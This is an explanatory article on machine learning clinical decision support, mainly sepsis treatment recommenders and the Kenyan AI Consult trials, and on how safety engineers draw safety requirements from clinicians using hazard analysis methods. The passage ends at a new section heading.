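# Machine learning in medical decision support and the safety requirements doctors set for it

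## How machine learning advises doctors

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a warning, a prediction or a recommendation but leaves the decision to the clinician. Older systems followed rules that people wrote, such as showing a message if a patient's potassium rises above a certain level. Machine learning systems derive their advice from data, often the records of many thousands of earlier patients. Some flag patients who are getting worse, some read scans and heart traces, and some answer questions about treatment. Researchers have also built systems that recommend drug doses.

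A machine learning system that advises doctors can do well on average and still recommend something that hardly any doctor would accept for a particular patient. Doctors often disagree about the best treatment, yet many can name decisions that are plainly unsafe, such as abruptly stopping a drug that is maintaining a patient's blood pressure. A safety requirement states such a judgement in clinical terms, as something the system must or must not do. How a developer can make a system meet a requirement depends on the system's inputs, its outputs and how it learned.

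### Four kinds of decision support

Early-warning systems scan the records of everyone in a ward or emergency department and raise an alert when a patient seems to be deteriorating. Sepsis Watch does this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from the time-stamped measurements that build up in the electronic record. A rapid-response nurse reviews the estimate and decides whether to escalate the case. In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) link this arrangement as a whole to faster antibiotic treatment, and note that staff may at times ignore an alert that merely interrupts them.

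Alerts vary widely in quality. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters with another sepsis alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they did not. The study did not randomize response times, so some of that gap may come from differences between the patients. The same review gives much worse figures for the widely installed Epic Sepsis Model. In an independent check, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

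Image-reading systems look for patterns in X-rays, skin photographs and similar recordings. The same methods work on an electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, summarises a large randomised trial of such software. The software analysed a patient's trace and sent the physician in charge a report, with a warning if it predicted a high risk of death. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% of those whose physicians received the reports died within 90 days, against 4.3% of the others. Most of the difference came from patients whose traces the software had classed as high risk.

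Treatment recommenders suggest what to do for a patient. The best-known is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London and their American collaborators published in 2018. It uses the condition of an intensive-care patient with sepsis to recommend doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug for the next four hours. Its designers intended a doctor to read the recommendation and then prescribe those doses or different ones.

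Language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text, answer clinical questions in prose. More usage data exist for OpenEvidence, an American platform, than for any other such platform. A clinician types a question, perhaps about which drug to try next in a patient with failing kidneys, and reads the answer. The clinician does not have to follow it, and the platform has no information about the patient beyond what the question contains.

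### Learning from labels and learning from rewards

Most early-warning and image-reading systems are built using supervised learning. The developer collects many past cases, each with inputs (age, heart rate, laboratory values) and a label recording what happened, for instance whether the patient went into septic shock within the next 12 hours. Training adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developer then tests the resulting function, called a model, on cases not used in training. This test detects overfitting, in which a model has memorised its training cases and performs poorly on new ones.

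A model is only as meaningful as its labels, and two models whose targets have the same name may be predicting rather different things. In *Data-driven decision support for individualised cardiovascular resuscitation in sepsis*, Catling, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) reviewed 73 studies of machine learning for sepsis, eight of which aimed to predict septic shock from the same public database. Those eight studies found between 25 and 4,786 episodes of septic shock in it because they selected patients differently. They also differed in how far ahead they tried to predict shock, from 15 minutes to 48 hours.

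Supervised learning also has a limit that matters more for treatment. It predicts what tends to happen under usual care, which may not be the best care. For example, a model may correctly predict that doctors will soon start a blood-pressure drug, but Catling and colleagues point out that it might be better to treat the source of a patient's infection earlier, so that the patient never needs the drug.

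Reinforcement learning tackles the choice of treatment directly. It treats care as a series of steps. At each step the patient is in some state, a summary of everything recorded about their condition. The system picks an action, such as a dose. The patient moves to a new state, and the system may receive a reward, a number that is high for good results and low or negative for bad ones. A policy is the mapping from states to actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of future rewards:

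G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the next step, r₂ the reward after the step following that, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count somewhat less. Because the sum includes future rewards, the system can learn to choose a dose that does little good now if it leads to a better state later. To compare actions, the algorithm estimates Q(s, a), the expected sum if the system takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. The best policy picks the action with the highest Q in each state.

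Medical systems mostly learn offline, from records of what doctors did and what followed, because a program cannot safely try bad doses on patients the way a chess program tries bad moves. The records show how a patient fared on the treatment the doctor chose, but not how the same patient would have fared on another. Doctors give the largest doses of blood-pressure drugs to the sickest people, many of whom die, so an algorithm that lacks some of the doctor's information may wrongly attribute the deaths to the drug. Statisticians call this confounding, and Catling and colleagues name it as the main weakness of reinforcement learning from hospital records.

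Choosing the reward is difficult. Patients care about survival, but it can be recorded only once per patient, possibly months after the decisions that the algorithm has to evaluate. Rewarding short-term improvements in blood pressure or in a score of organ function gives the algorithm much more to learn from, but those improvements may not lead to long-term survival.

### Sepsis and its two disputed treatments

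In sepsis, the response to an infection goes out of control and damages the body's own organs. Blood pressure often falls, and the organs then receive too little blood. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how doctors reason about sepsis, describes the two main treatments for the low pressure. Intravenous fluid adds volume to the circulation. Vasopressors, such as noradrenaline, raise the pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors may later have to give diuretics, which make the body shed the added fluid.

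Too much fluid leaks into the tissues and lungs, and too much vasopressor can cut off blood supply to the organs it is meant to protect. The long-standing recommendation for septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, is to start with 30 millilitres of salt solution per kilogram of body weight, or a little over two litres for a 70 kg person. A US government quality measure called SEP-1 holds hospitals to a fixed first dose of fluid. Critics argue that many of these patients have slack blood vessels rather than a shortage of fluid, and that giving them more fluid helps little.

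Trials have not settled how much fluid to give. Nguyen and colleagues describe one from Africa in which patients given aggressive fluid treatment had worse breathing and higher mortality. In richer countries, a trial in intensive care found no difference in deaths between restricted fluid and usual care. Another, in emergency departments, compared early vasopressors and less fluid with more liberal fluid use. Its investigators stopped it about two-thirds of the way through, once it was clear that the two strategies' results would not differ much. Patients in these two trials had already received roughly the standard first dose, so the results help doctors decide what to do next but provide little evidence on whether to give that dose. In a more recent trial, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, doctors tailored treatment to the individual, giving extra fluid only to patients whose circulation responded to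 it and starting vasopressors early in those with signs of slack blood vessels. These patients needed organ support for a shorter time.

The average sepsis patient seems to do about equally well on quite different doses, but individual patients probably do better on some doses than on others. This makes sepsis attractive for reinforcement learning and also makes the results hard to judge, because there is no agreed correct dose to compare them with.

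### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built from MIMIC-III, the third version of the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. This database holds anonymised records of 61,532 admissions to the intensive-care units of one Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012, and researchers elsewhere can use it. The team selected 17,083 admissions with sepsis and extracted 48 variables for each, including vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses and treatments. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps.

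An algorithm then sorted the four-hour snapshots into 750 groups by similarity, and each group became a state. To define the actions, the team divided fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each. One level was no dose, and the other four each covered a quarter of the doses doctors had given.

| Level | Intravenous fluid over four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor rate (micrograms per kg per minute, as noradrenaline) |
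|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

Any fluid level can go with any vasopressor level, which gives 25 combinations. The reward was +100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with no reward before then. With the discount factor γ set at 0.99, a survival reward at the last of 18 steps still counts for about 84 at the first, so a late death weighs nearly as much as an early one.

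The team estimated the effects of each dose by counting how often patients moved from one state to another after receiving it. For example, if doctors had given a combination of doses 200 times to patients in one state, and 30 of those patients had next moved to a particular worse state, the model would assign that move a probability of 0.15. The team excluded moves that occurred fewer than five times, which kept the system from recommending treatments that doctors had rarely tried. A standard procedure then uses these probabilities and the rewards to find the best action for each of the 750 states. It starts with a random policy, calculates that policy's values, switches every state to the action with the highest Q, and repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing.

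Komorowski and colleagues built 500 such models from different random selections of patients, kept the one that looked most reliably good, and tested it on a second database with 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. No patient was treated on its advice, so the team estimated its results by off-policy evaluation, a family of methods for judging a new policy from records of other people's decisions. On the scale from −100 to +100, the doctors' treatment scored 56.9 and the system's policy 84.5. On average, the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the second database were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and its advice would have raised that to 30%.

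Without the discount, a score of 56.9 corresponds to about 78 survivors in 100 and a score of 84.5 to about 92. Such a large gain would be astonishing in a disease where, as the same paper notes, a decade or more of attempts at new treatments had failed to lower mortality, which is a reason to doubt the estimate. The team also showed that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses happened to match the system's suggestions, and rose as the doses moved away from them. Good advice would explain this pattern, but it would also appear if doctors departed from ordinary doses mainly in patients who were already dying.

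Later studies nevertheless followed the AI Clinician's example. Of the 73 studies that Catling and colleagues reviewed, 26 used reinforcement learning, and all 26 concerned fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. Across all 73, 63% relied on the MIMIC database, so much of this research on treating sepsis reflects the practice of a single hospital. The Imperial group later worked with safety engineers at the University of York. According to the York project page *Safety of the AI clinician*, they retrained the system with penalties for breaking rules set by intensive-care experts.

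### How widely doctors use such systems

Few recommenders of this kind have been tested in patient care. Catling and colleagues, whose search ended in September 2021, found that four of the 73 systems had reached a trial in which they could affect care, and three of those either learned very little from data or worked within fixed physiological principles. Little had changed in intensive care more broadly by February 2026. Kildal (2026), an intensive care doctor, writes in *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* that very few promising models are tested in routine care, and cites a count of only 86 randomised evaluations of machine learning in real clinical settings up to 2024, across all fields of medicine worldwide.

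Language models have spread quickly among clinicians. A study in the journal *JAMA* in October 2026 followed about 950,000 American physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who used OpenEvidence. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the platform's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that they sent about 270 million queries in that period. Just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, especially treatment; diagnosis made up 13.9%. Clinicians often asked about matters outside their own specialty, where they are least able to spot a bad answer. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog essay on the study, puts the share of such questions at 35% to 88%, depending on the specialty, with emergency medicine highest. The essay also notes that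 three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and that the data cover only use, so they cannot show whether the answers were right or whether patients benefited.

Surveys of the whole profession give lower figures. The American Medical Association (AMA) reports in its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* that 81% of physicians use AI professionally, a figure that includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers. The survey found that 72% had built at least one use into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. Much of this use has little to do with advice on a particular patient. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care, followed by drafting notes and instructions, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) reports a similar pattern at a European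 university hospital that put a language model inside its own record system. In five months, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information and get help with documents.

### Field studies of AI Consult

The best evidence on what language-model advice does for patients comes from Kenya. Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see patients on their own and often have no senior colleague to ask. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic record. As the officer fills in the record, the software automatically sends the notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model checks them against instructions that reflect Kenyan treatment guidelines and returns comments on the diagnosis and treatment, with a red alert where the notes suggest something wrong or harmful. The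 officer can then change the plan or carry on. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed a whooshing sound in an infant's heart "on any other day". She credited the tool, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Penda and OpenAI first studied the tool together in a quality-improvement project covering about 40,000 visits. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool. They calculated that at Penda alone it would avert diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. All the officers surveyed said it improved the care they gave. However, physicians identified the errors by reviewing written records, which could improve without patients becoming healthier.

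*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports less favorable results from the tool's earlier use, between July and September 2024. A panel of physicians reviewed records of 1,469 visits and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). In 67 visits, the harmful advice reached the final notes. In 118 visits, however, the tool led officers to remove a risk that their first notes had contained.

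The newest and strongest study is *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The trial randomised officers rather than patients, because what an officer learned from the tool with one patient could affect how they treated the next. Fifty-two officers had AI Consult and 51 used the same record system without it. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other.

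After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher), even though the raw failure rate was higher with it. This is probably because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401; at another, the numbers were 90 and 585. In absolute terms, the trial is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

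The written record improved, much as it had in the earlier project. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were clearly more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. But the investigators mostly found no gain when they counted specific actions. Correct use of antibiotics, handling of high blood pressure and referrals for malnourished children were about the same in both groups. The tool cost four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

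A panel also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought their choice was justified in only 284 of the 1,000. Officers often did not fully follow good advice, which may be one reason why better notes did not lead to clearly better health.

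Thirty-three patients in the trial died or were admitted to hospital, and independent reviewers traced none of these events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that this does not prove the tool is safe, because the trial was too small to detect rare harms. They also caution that Penda already audits its clinics closely, which leaves less room for improvement than in a public clinic with fewer resources, and that a newer model than GPT-4o might do better. Simulations after the trial suggested that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and the investigators decided not to extend the trial.

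## Getting safety requirements from doctors

In the Penda trial, a panel judged the software's advice after clinical officers had received it. Before anyone uses a system, safety engineers try to work out what advice would be unsafe. They search for hazards, which are situations that could harm a patient if nothing controls them, using methods that began in industries such as chemicals and nuclear power. A doctor who takes part answers a series of narrow questions about one treatment in one setting, instead of a general question about what would make the software safe.

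Jia's (2021) doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, gives a full worked example. It concerns a reinforcement learning system that, like the AI Clinician, recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor in sepsis. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers carried out the analysis.

### Mapping the workflow

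The team first maps how staff treat the patient and marks where the software's output enters. Jia's map begins with screening, where staff suspect sepsis if a patient's early warning score, a sum of points for abnormal vital signs, is above 3 and there is at least one red flag, such as new confusion. A doctor chooses initial doses, then sees the software's recommendation, then makes a final decision. A nurse prepares and gives the drug.

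Most advisory systems show their recommendation first. Jia had doctors make their own choice before seeing the advice, so that a later trial could count how often it changed a correct decision to a wrong one. Such changes would be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of checking it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) describes the drawback of this arrangement as a dilemma: the software adds little if doctors take the time to form their own opinion, but they are accepting its advice blindly if they do not.

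Mapping a clinical pathway is hard. Jia found that pathways are often weakly defined and full of unstated assumptions, and that quite different versions exist for the same condition. In *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) asked intensive-care staff at three London hospitals how they treat sepsis, and the staff described no fixed sequence. Consultants set limits for the vasopressor dose, and only experienced nurses may adjust the dose within those limits. A map that showed only the doctor's order would therefore miss many of the dose changes.

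### Asking what could go wrong

The best-known way to search a workflow for hazards is HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which comes from the chemical industry. The team takes each flow in the plant, such as coolant through a pipe, and combines it with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late". Each combination describes a deviation, such as no coolant or late coolant. The team discusses whether it could happen, what would cause it and what harm it would do. The same guide words can be applied to a drug flowing into a patient.

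Jia used a version for computer systems called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which follows flows of information and has its own guide words. "Omission" means that something needed does not happen, and "commission" that something happens when nobody needs it. The others are "early", "late" and "incorrect". Applied to vasopressors, they produced six hazards:

| Guide word | Hazard | Severity |
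|---|---|---|
| Omission | Patient gets no vasopressor | Considerable |
| Commission | Patient gets an unnecessary vasopressor | Considerable |
| Incorrect | Patient gets the wrong vasopressor | Major or considerable |
| Incorrect | A single dose is wrong | Considerable |
| Incorrect | The dose changes suddenly from one step to the next | Major or considerable |
| Late | Patient gets the vasopressor late | Considerable |
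| Early | Not analysed, because research on early vasopressors is unsettled | – |

The sudden change is easy to overlook, because each of the two doses may be reasonable on its own. Noradrenaline has a half-life of minutes at most, so a patient reacts to a new dose very quickly. A sharp drop in the dose can cause a collapse in blood pressure, kidney failure or a heart attack, and a sharp rise can disturb the heart rhythm or fill the lungs with fluid. Either can cause a stroke. Doctors avoid this by changing the dose gradually. Habli and colleagues had already explained that the AI Clinician might not do so, because it bases each recommendation on the patient's present state and ignores earlier ones.

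To find the causes of each hazard, the team worked backwards from the nurse giving the drug to the data entering the software. It found 19 possible causes of a sudden change. Six arise when the nurse gives the drug, such as a kinked line or a miscalculated dose. Three are in the doctor's final decision, five in the design of the model and five in its input data, such as when someone enters another patient's results. This also showed how one kind of deviation can become another. For example, a missing test result can delay a dose. The team ruled out some deviations. For instance, the software could not recommend a drug the patient was allergic to, because it recommended only an amount, expressed as the equivalent dose of noradrenaline.

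### From a hazard to a requirement

Engineers normally rank hazards by risk, which combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. Jia's tables rate severity on a five-step scale, from minor to catastrophic, but have no column for likelihood. The scale comes from DCB0160, which NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes as the clinical risk standard for organisations that deploy health software. A consultant can judge severity from knowledge of the drug, but there are no failure records for a system that has never been used. The ranking is therefore provisional until tests show how often the model recommends hazardous doses.

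For the sudden change, the team wrote this main requirement: "Sudden changes in recommended dose shall be close to clinician practice." Five supporting requirements say how to build a model that meets it:

- The model's description of the patient must contain enough information to control sudden changes.
- The reward must reflect the clinical outcome that doctors want.
- Training must penalise hazardous behaviour.
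- Developers must tune the model's settings on separate validation data.
- Developers must select patients by a recognised definition of sepsis.

A consultant can say that a jump in dose is dangerous, but needs a machine learning engineer to say which parts of the model could cause one. The five supporting requirements cover only the five causes in the model's design. Jia leaves the five data problems to be handled in the design of the user interface, and the remaining nine causes need safeguards in how staff work and in equipment such as the infusion pump. Jia then retrained the dosing system to meet the requirements.

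### A bow-tie for an overdose

Once a team has identified the hazards, it can use a bow-tie diagram to see which ones lack safeguards. The unwanted event goes in the middle, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. On the lines connecting them, the team writes the barriers that should stop a cause from leading to the event or the event from leading to harm. Jia drew two linked bow-ties, one for the software recommending a sharp change in dose and one for the patient receiving it.

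Suppose instead that the software recommends far too much noradrenaline for a patient. Jia's analysis supplies most of the causes and effects, and the barriers combine Jia's with ordinary intensive-care practice. On the left of the diagram are the causes of the recommendation:

| Cause | Barrier before the recommendation |
|---|---|
| The model lacks information that matters, such as the change from the last dose | Doctors help choose the inputs, and developers add the missing one |
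| Training rewards survival but ignores dangerous doses | Developers add a penalty and compare the model's doses with doctors' doses |
| Staff enter another patient's results or use the wrong unit | The software checks the patient's identity and questions implausible values |

On the right is what could follow:

| Consequence | Barrier after the recommendation |
|---|---|
| The doctor prescribes the overdose | The doctor has already chosen a dose, and the screen shows the current dose and the main reasons for the new one |
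| The nurse sets the pump to the overdose | The nurse questions the order with the doctor |
| Blood pressure rises dangerously | A monitor sounds an alarm, and the nurse lowers the dose in steps |

Every barrier on the right depends at least partly on someone paying attention. If the doctor and the nurse both trust the software, two of these barriers can fail for the same reason, so they protect the patient less than two independent barriers would. The last barrier works only because noradrenaline wears off quickly. For a drug that stayed in the body for days, the team would need stronger barriers on the left.

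### When nothing has broken

Some accidents happen even though every part works as designed, for example when a doctor misreads a program's correct but confusing explanation. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits such cases because it treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the process and what feedback they receive. For every control action, the analyst works out whether harm could follow if someone failed to take it, took it wrongly, took it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too late. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons each unsafe action might occur. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), the losses can include death, injury, or the loss of anything else that people affected by the system value, but most guidance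 on the method concerns traditional safety-critical systems such as nuclear power plants.

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to software that helps clinicians diagnose disease from images. It covers only the interaction between clinician and software, deliberately excluding poor data and algorithm errors. Its five hazards include relying too much on the software, dismissing it without consideration, and receiving unclear explanations from it. From these hazards it derives 12 unsafe control actions, such as a clinician accepting a diagnosis without checking it, and 22 scenarios that could lead to those actions.

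Some of the resulting constraints only turn a hazard into a prohibition. One is that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the system, which nobody can build into software or check directly. The six design guidelines are more usable:

- Explain each diagnosis clearly and in clinical terms.
- Show what the system is doing and how confident it is.
- Let clinicians ask for more explanation.
- Encourage them to check the advice without dismissing it.
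- Point out where explanations conflict.
- Keep the screen uncluttered.

Hagiwara and colleagues link each guideline to the unsafe actions it addresses and to a feature of a prototype screen. For instance, because explanations can be misleading, the screen shows a score for how closely different explanation methods agree.

Hagiwara and colleagues tested the idea behind this score on 40 skin images, using a program that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles. Two of the methods highlight the parts of an image that influenced the program, and the highlighted areas overlapped by an average of only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two others measure the influence of broader visual concepts, and their agreement averaged 0.70 on a different measure. The researchers treat agreement of 0.4 or less as a warning sign. In their example, the program confidently diagnoses melanoma in an unusual mole,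 but an overlap of 0.363 prompts the clinician to look again.

An overlap of 0.4 is far above the average. Given the reported average and spread, the large majority of the 40 images must fall below 0.4, and clinicians would learn very little from a warning on nearly every image. Hagiwara and colleagues also acknowledge that several methods can agree and all reflect the same error. They leave tests with clinicians to future work, so there is no evidence yet that following the guidelines makes diagnosis safer.

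### Choosing a method

Hagiwara and colleagues chose STPA because they judged that it represents the interaction between people and software explicitly, while the guide-word methods HAZOP and SHARD do so only moderately. Guide words can still reveal problems in that interaction, and Jia used them to identify automation bias as a cause. They are quick and thorough for a dosing system, where the main worry is that a wrong number passes from one step to the next. STPA takes more work and requires detailed knowledge of both the system and the clinical workflow, but it is worth the effort when the danger lies in how people and software respond to each other. A bow-tie is most useful after either method, for checking that each cause has a barrier.

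Teams can combine SHARD and STPA, as Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) did in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* for a two-armed robot that supports patients who cannot hold the position needed for a breast X-ray. SHARD covered technical and procedural deviations, and STPA covered unsafe actions while the patient and radiographer interacted with the robot. Many of the hazards came from premature or badly timed actions, or from people misunderstanding what the robot was doing, rather than from broken parts.

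### Tracing a hazard to the model

A requirement such as "avoid sudden dose changes" applies to the treatment as a whole, so developers still have to work out what the model must do. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for this. The first two of its six stages deal with requirements, and the last deals with deployment.

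In the first stage, the team decides how much of a system-level requirement the machine learning component is responsible for meeting. If a clinician independently checks every output, the component may be responsible for less, but the team has to allow for automation bias. In the second stage, the team rewrites the component's share as requirements that can be measured on the model. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must locate pedestrians near a crossing. The model is then required to draw a box around each pedestrian that is at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. For cancer screening, the team would set rates of correct and false detections, taking into account how well human experts do and how closely someone checks the output.

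AMLAS always calls for performance requirements, which define how good the model's outputs must be, and robustness requirements, which define the range of conditions over which they must stay that good. For example, a sepsis team might limit how much the recommended dose can change between steps (performance) and require the model to keep to that limit when a laboratory result is missing (robustness).

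Experts then review whether a model that met these requirements would make the system safe, or the team tests this in a simulation. The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* recommends interviews and simulations with the people involved for both finding and checking requirements, but not as the only method. The check matters because AMLAS takes the system-level requirements as given. If the doctors and engineers missed a hazard earlier, developers can follow every later stage correctly and still leave that hazard uncontrolled.

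Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, but demonstrates this on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding, not on treatment. In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (2022), Laher, Brackstone and colleagues reviewed AMLAS for healthcare with two companies that make medical software. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds advice on which hazard methods to use and when to involve clinicians. It warns that engineers and safety specialists working alone are unlikely to identify the hazards correctly.

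### What doctors can put into words

In their London study, Micocci and colleagues, including Komorowski, who helped develop the AI Clinician, showed staff the records of a 45-year-old woman with severe sepsis at four, seven and ten hours into treatment. The AI Clinician recommended about two to six times as much fluid as she had received, and at most about a third as much vasopressor.

One of the three nurses objected to the extra fluid because the patient was producing little urine and might become overloaded. This nurse would also have stopped the vasopressor before mean arterial pressure reached the target of 65. A senior nurse accepted the fluid at first, but wanted to reduce it or stop the vasopressor once the pressure was on target. The third would have kept the vasopressor and cut the fluid. The nurses did not agree on a single correct dose, but two of them used urine output to judge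 whether more fluid was safe, and a safety requirement could be based on that.

Exact thresholds are harder to get. Jia's main requirement is worded as "close to clinician practice", with no number, so someone still has to decide how large a change counts as sudden. Hawkins and colleagues explain that this task is unfamiliar because, in ordinary care, people accept that a clinician will interpret a vague standard of tolerable risk for each patient. When a model takes over part of the decision, experts and developers have to define that standard while they design the model.

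Doctors also handle exceptions that they might never think to list. Habli and colleagues describe a patient whose record suggests a need for more fluid, although a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. The electronic record cannot capture all the ways a patient loses fluid. A doctor may also ignore a wildly abnormal blood result because a faulty sample is the most likely explanation. Interviewers can ask about such cases one by one, but Habli and colleagues doubt that anyone can specify clinical intentions completely. They conclude that developers cannot settle every safety question before a system is in use.

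A screening model that catches more cancers will usually also raise more false alarms, and choosing a balance between the two is not a purely technical decision. NHS Digital says that no single balance suits every use, and that developers must justify their choice for each clinical purpose. Doctors can help by comparing specific errors, since some are much worse than others. In a driving example from Hawkins and colleagues, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30.

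### What clinicians ask for besides correct advice

The staff in the London study wanted to know the reasons for the software's recommendations. The senior nurse, for example, could not understand why it kept recommending a small dose of vasopressor after the blood pressure had reached its target. Participants also expected to overrule the software when they disagreed. A doctor in their first year after medical school would follow it on a night shift only if its advice was sensible and matched their own view, and would rather have a colleague's second opinion.

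This evidence is limited because the study had only eight or nine participants (the abstract gives nine, the methods section eight), all from one group of hospitals, and the treatment comparison used a single patient. The answers also have mixed implications, since clinicians who follow only the advice they already agree with are fairly safe from bad recommendations but gain little from good ones.

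A request for reasons is difficult to turn into a requirement because, as NHS Digital points out, the meaning of words such as "explainability" depends on who defines them and for whom. NHS Digital recommends that clinicians, engineers and safety specialists agree on the meaning early and for each use. For the senior nurse, a useful explanation might be one sentence on why the vasopressor should continue. A chart of the model's most important inputs might not explain that.

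Clinicians also need alerts that are usually right, and the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were not. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) discusses a Danish trial of software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software recognised cardiac arrests better than the call operators did, but its alerts did not significantly improve the operators' performance. The trial did not investigate why, but Sujan and colleagues suggest that false alarms may have reduced the operators' confidence in the software, or that the operators may already have been too good to improve much.

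Sujan and colleagues planned 15 to 20 interviews of their own at the Welsh ambulance service, with call operators, paramedics, managers, computing staff and others. Under their protocol, the software has to understand callers who speak Welsh, a requirement that comes from the setting and that no general list would contain. There may be too few cardiac arrest calls in Welsh to train the software well.

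### Who takes part, and how experts settle disagreements

Jia's team included no nurses, pharmacists or patients, yet nearly a third of the causes it identified for a sudden dose change arise while a nurse is giving the drug. In one, a syringe contains only salt solution because someone forgot to add the drug. The team could not ask the nurses and pharmacists who deal with such errors how often they occur or what usually prevents them. Habli and colleagues note that nurses, who adjust treatment from minute to minute, may also work differently from the doctors who set the overall plan.

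Other projects have involved more people. Stefanakos and colleagues defined their robot's workflow with clinicians and patient representatives. Front-line staff helped design the early-warning system Sepsis Watch, although Jia points out that its developers did not describe any early role for safety engineers. Patients could be especially helpful in deciding which harms matter most. For example, a patient may fear a stroke more than a longer stay in intensive care, but a doctor cannot assume this.

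Involving more people produces more disagreement, and how a team settles it affects the result. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retina specialists labelled images of the eye. When the specialists discussed their differences until they agreed, the same model made 30% fewer errors than when the researchers took a majority vote. Discussion gives a specialist who noticed something the others missed a chance to convince them, when a vote could have discarded that specialist's view.

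Discussion works less well when the experts disagree because the evidence is unsettled. A team can then write requirements only for what its members agree is unsafe, and record what it left out and why. AMLAS calls for a similar record, a written justification of each requirement that includes its assumptions and trade-offs. Jia's team left the guide word "early" unanalysed and noted that research on early vasopressors was still under way. Later reviewers can find the gap from that note, but the requirements still don't cover it. The AI Clinician would have put many more patients on vasopressors than doctors did. A requirement about sudden dose changes would not prevent a similar system from starting the drug too soon at a small dose.

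## Turning a requirement into a rule a computer can check

A rule is a safety requirement rewritten so that a computer can decide from recorded data whether the system met it. For example, a computer can check whether a change in dose is "close to clinician practice" only after someone decides which drug and which patients the requirement covers, how large a change is too large, and over what period.

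### The parts of a rule

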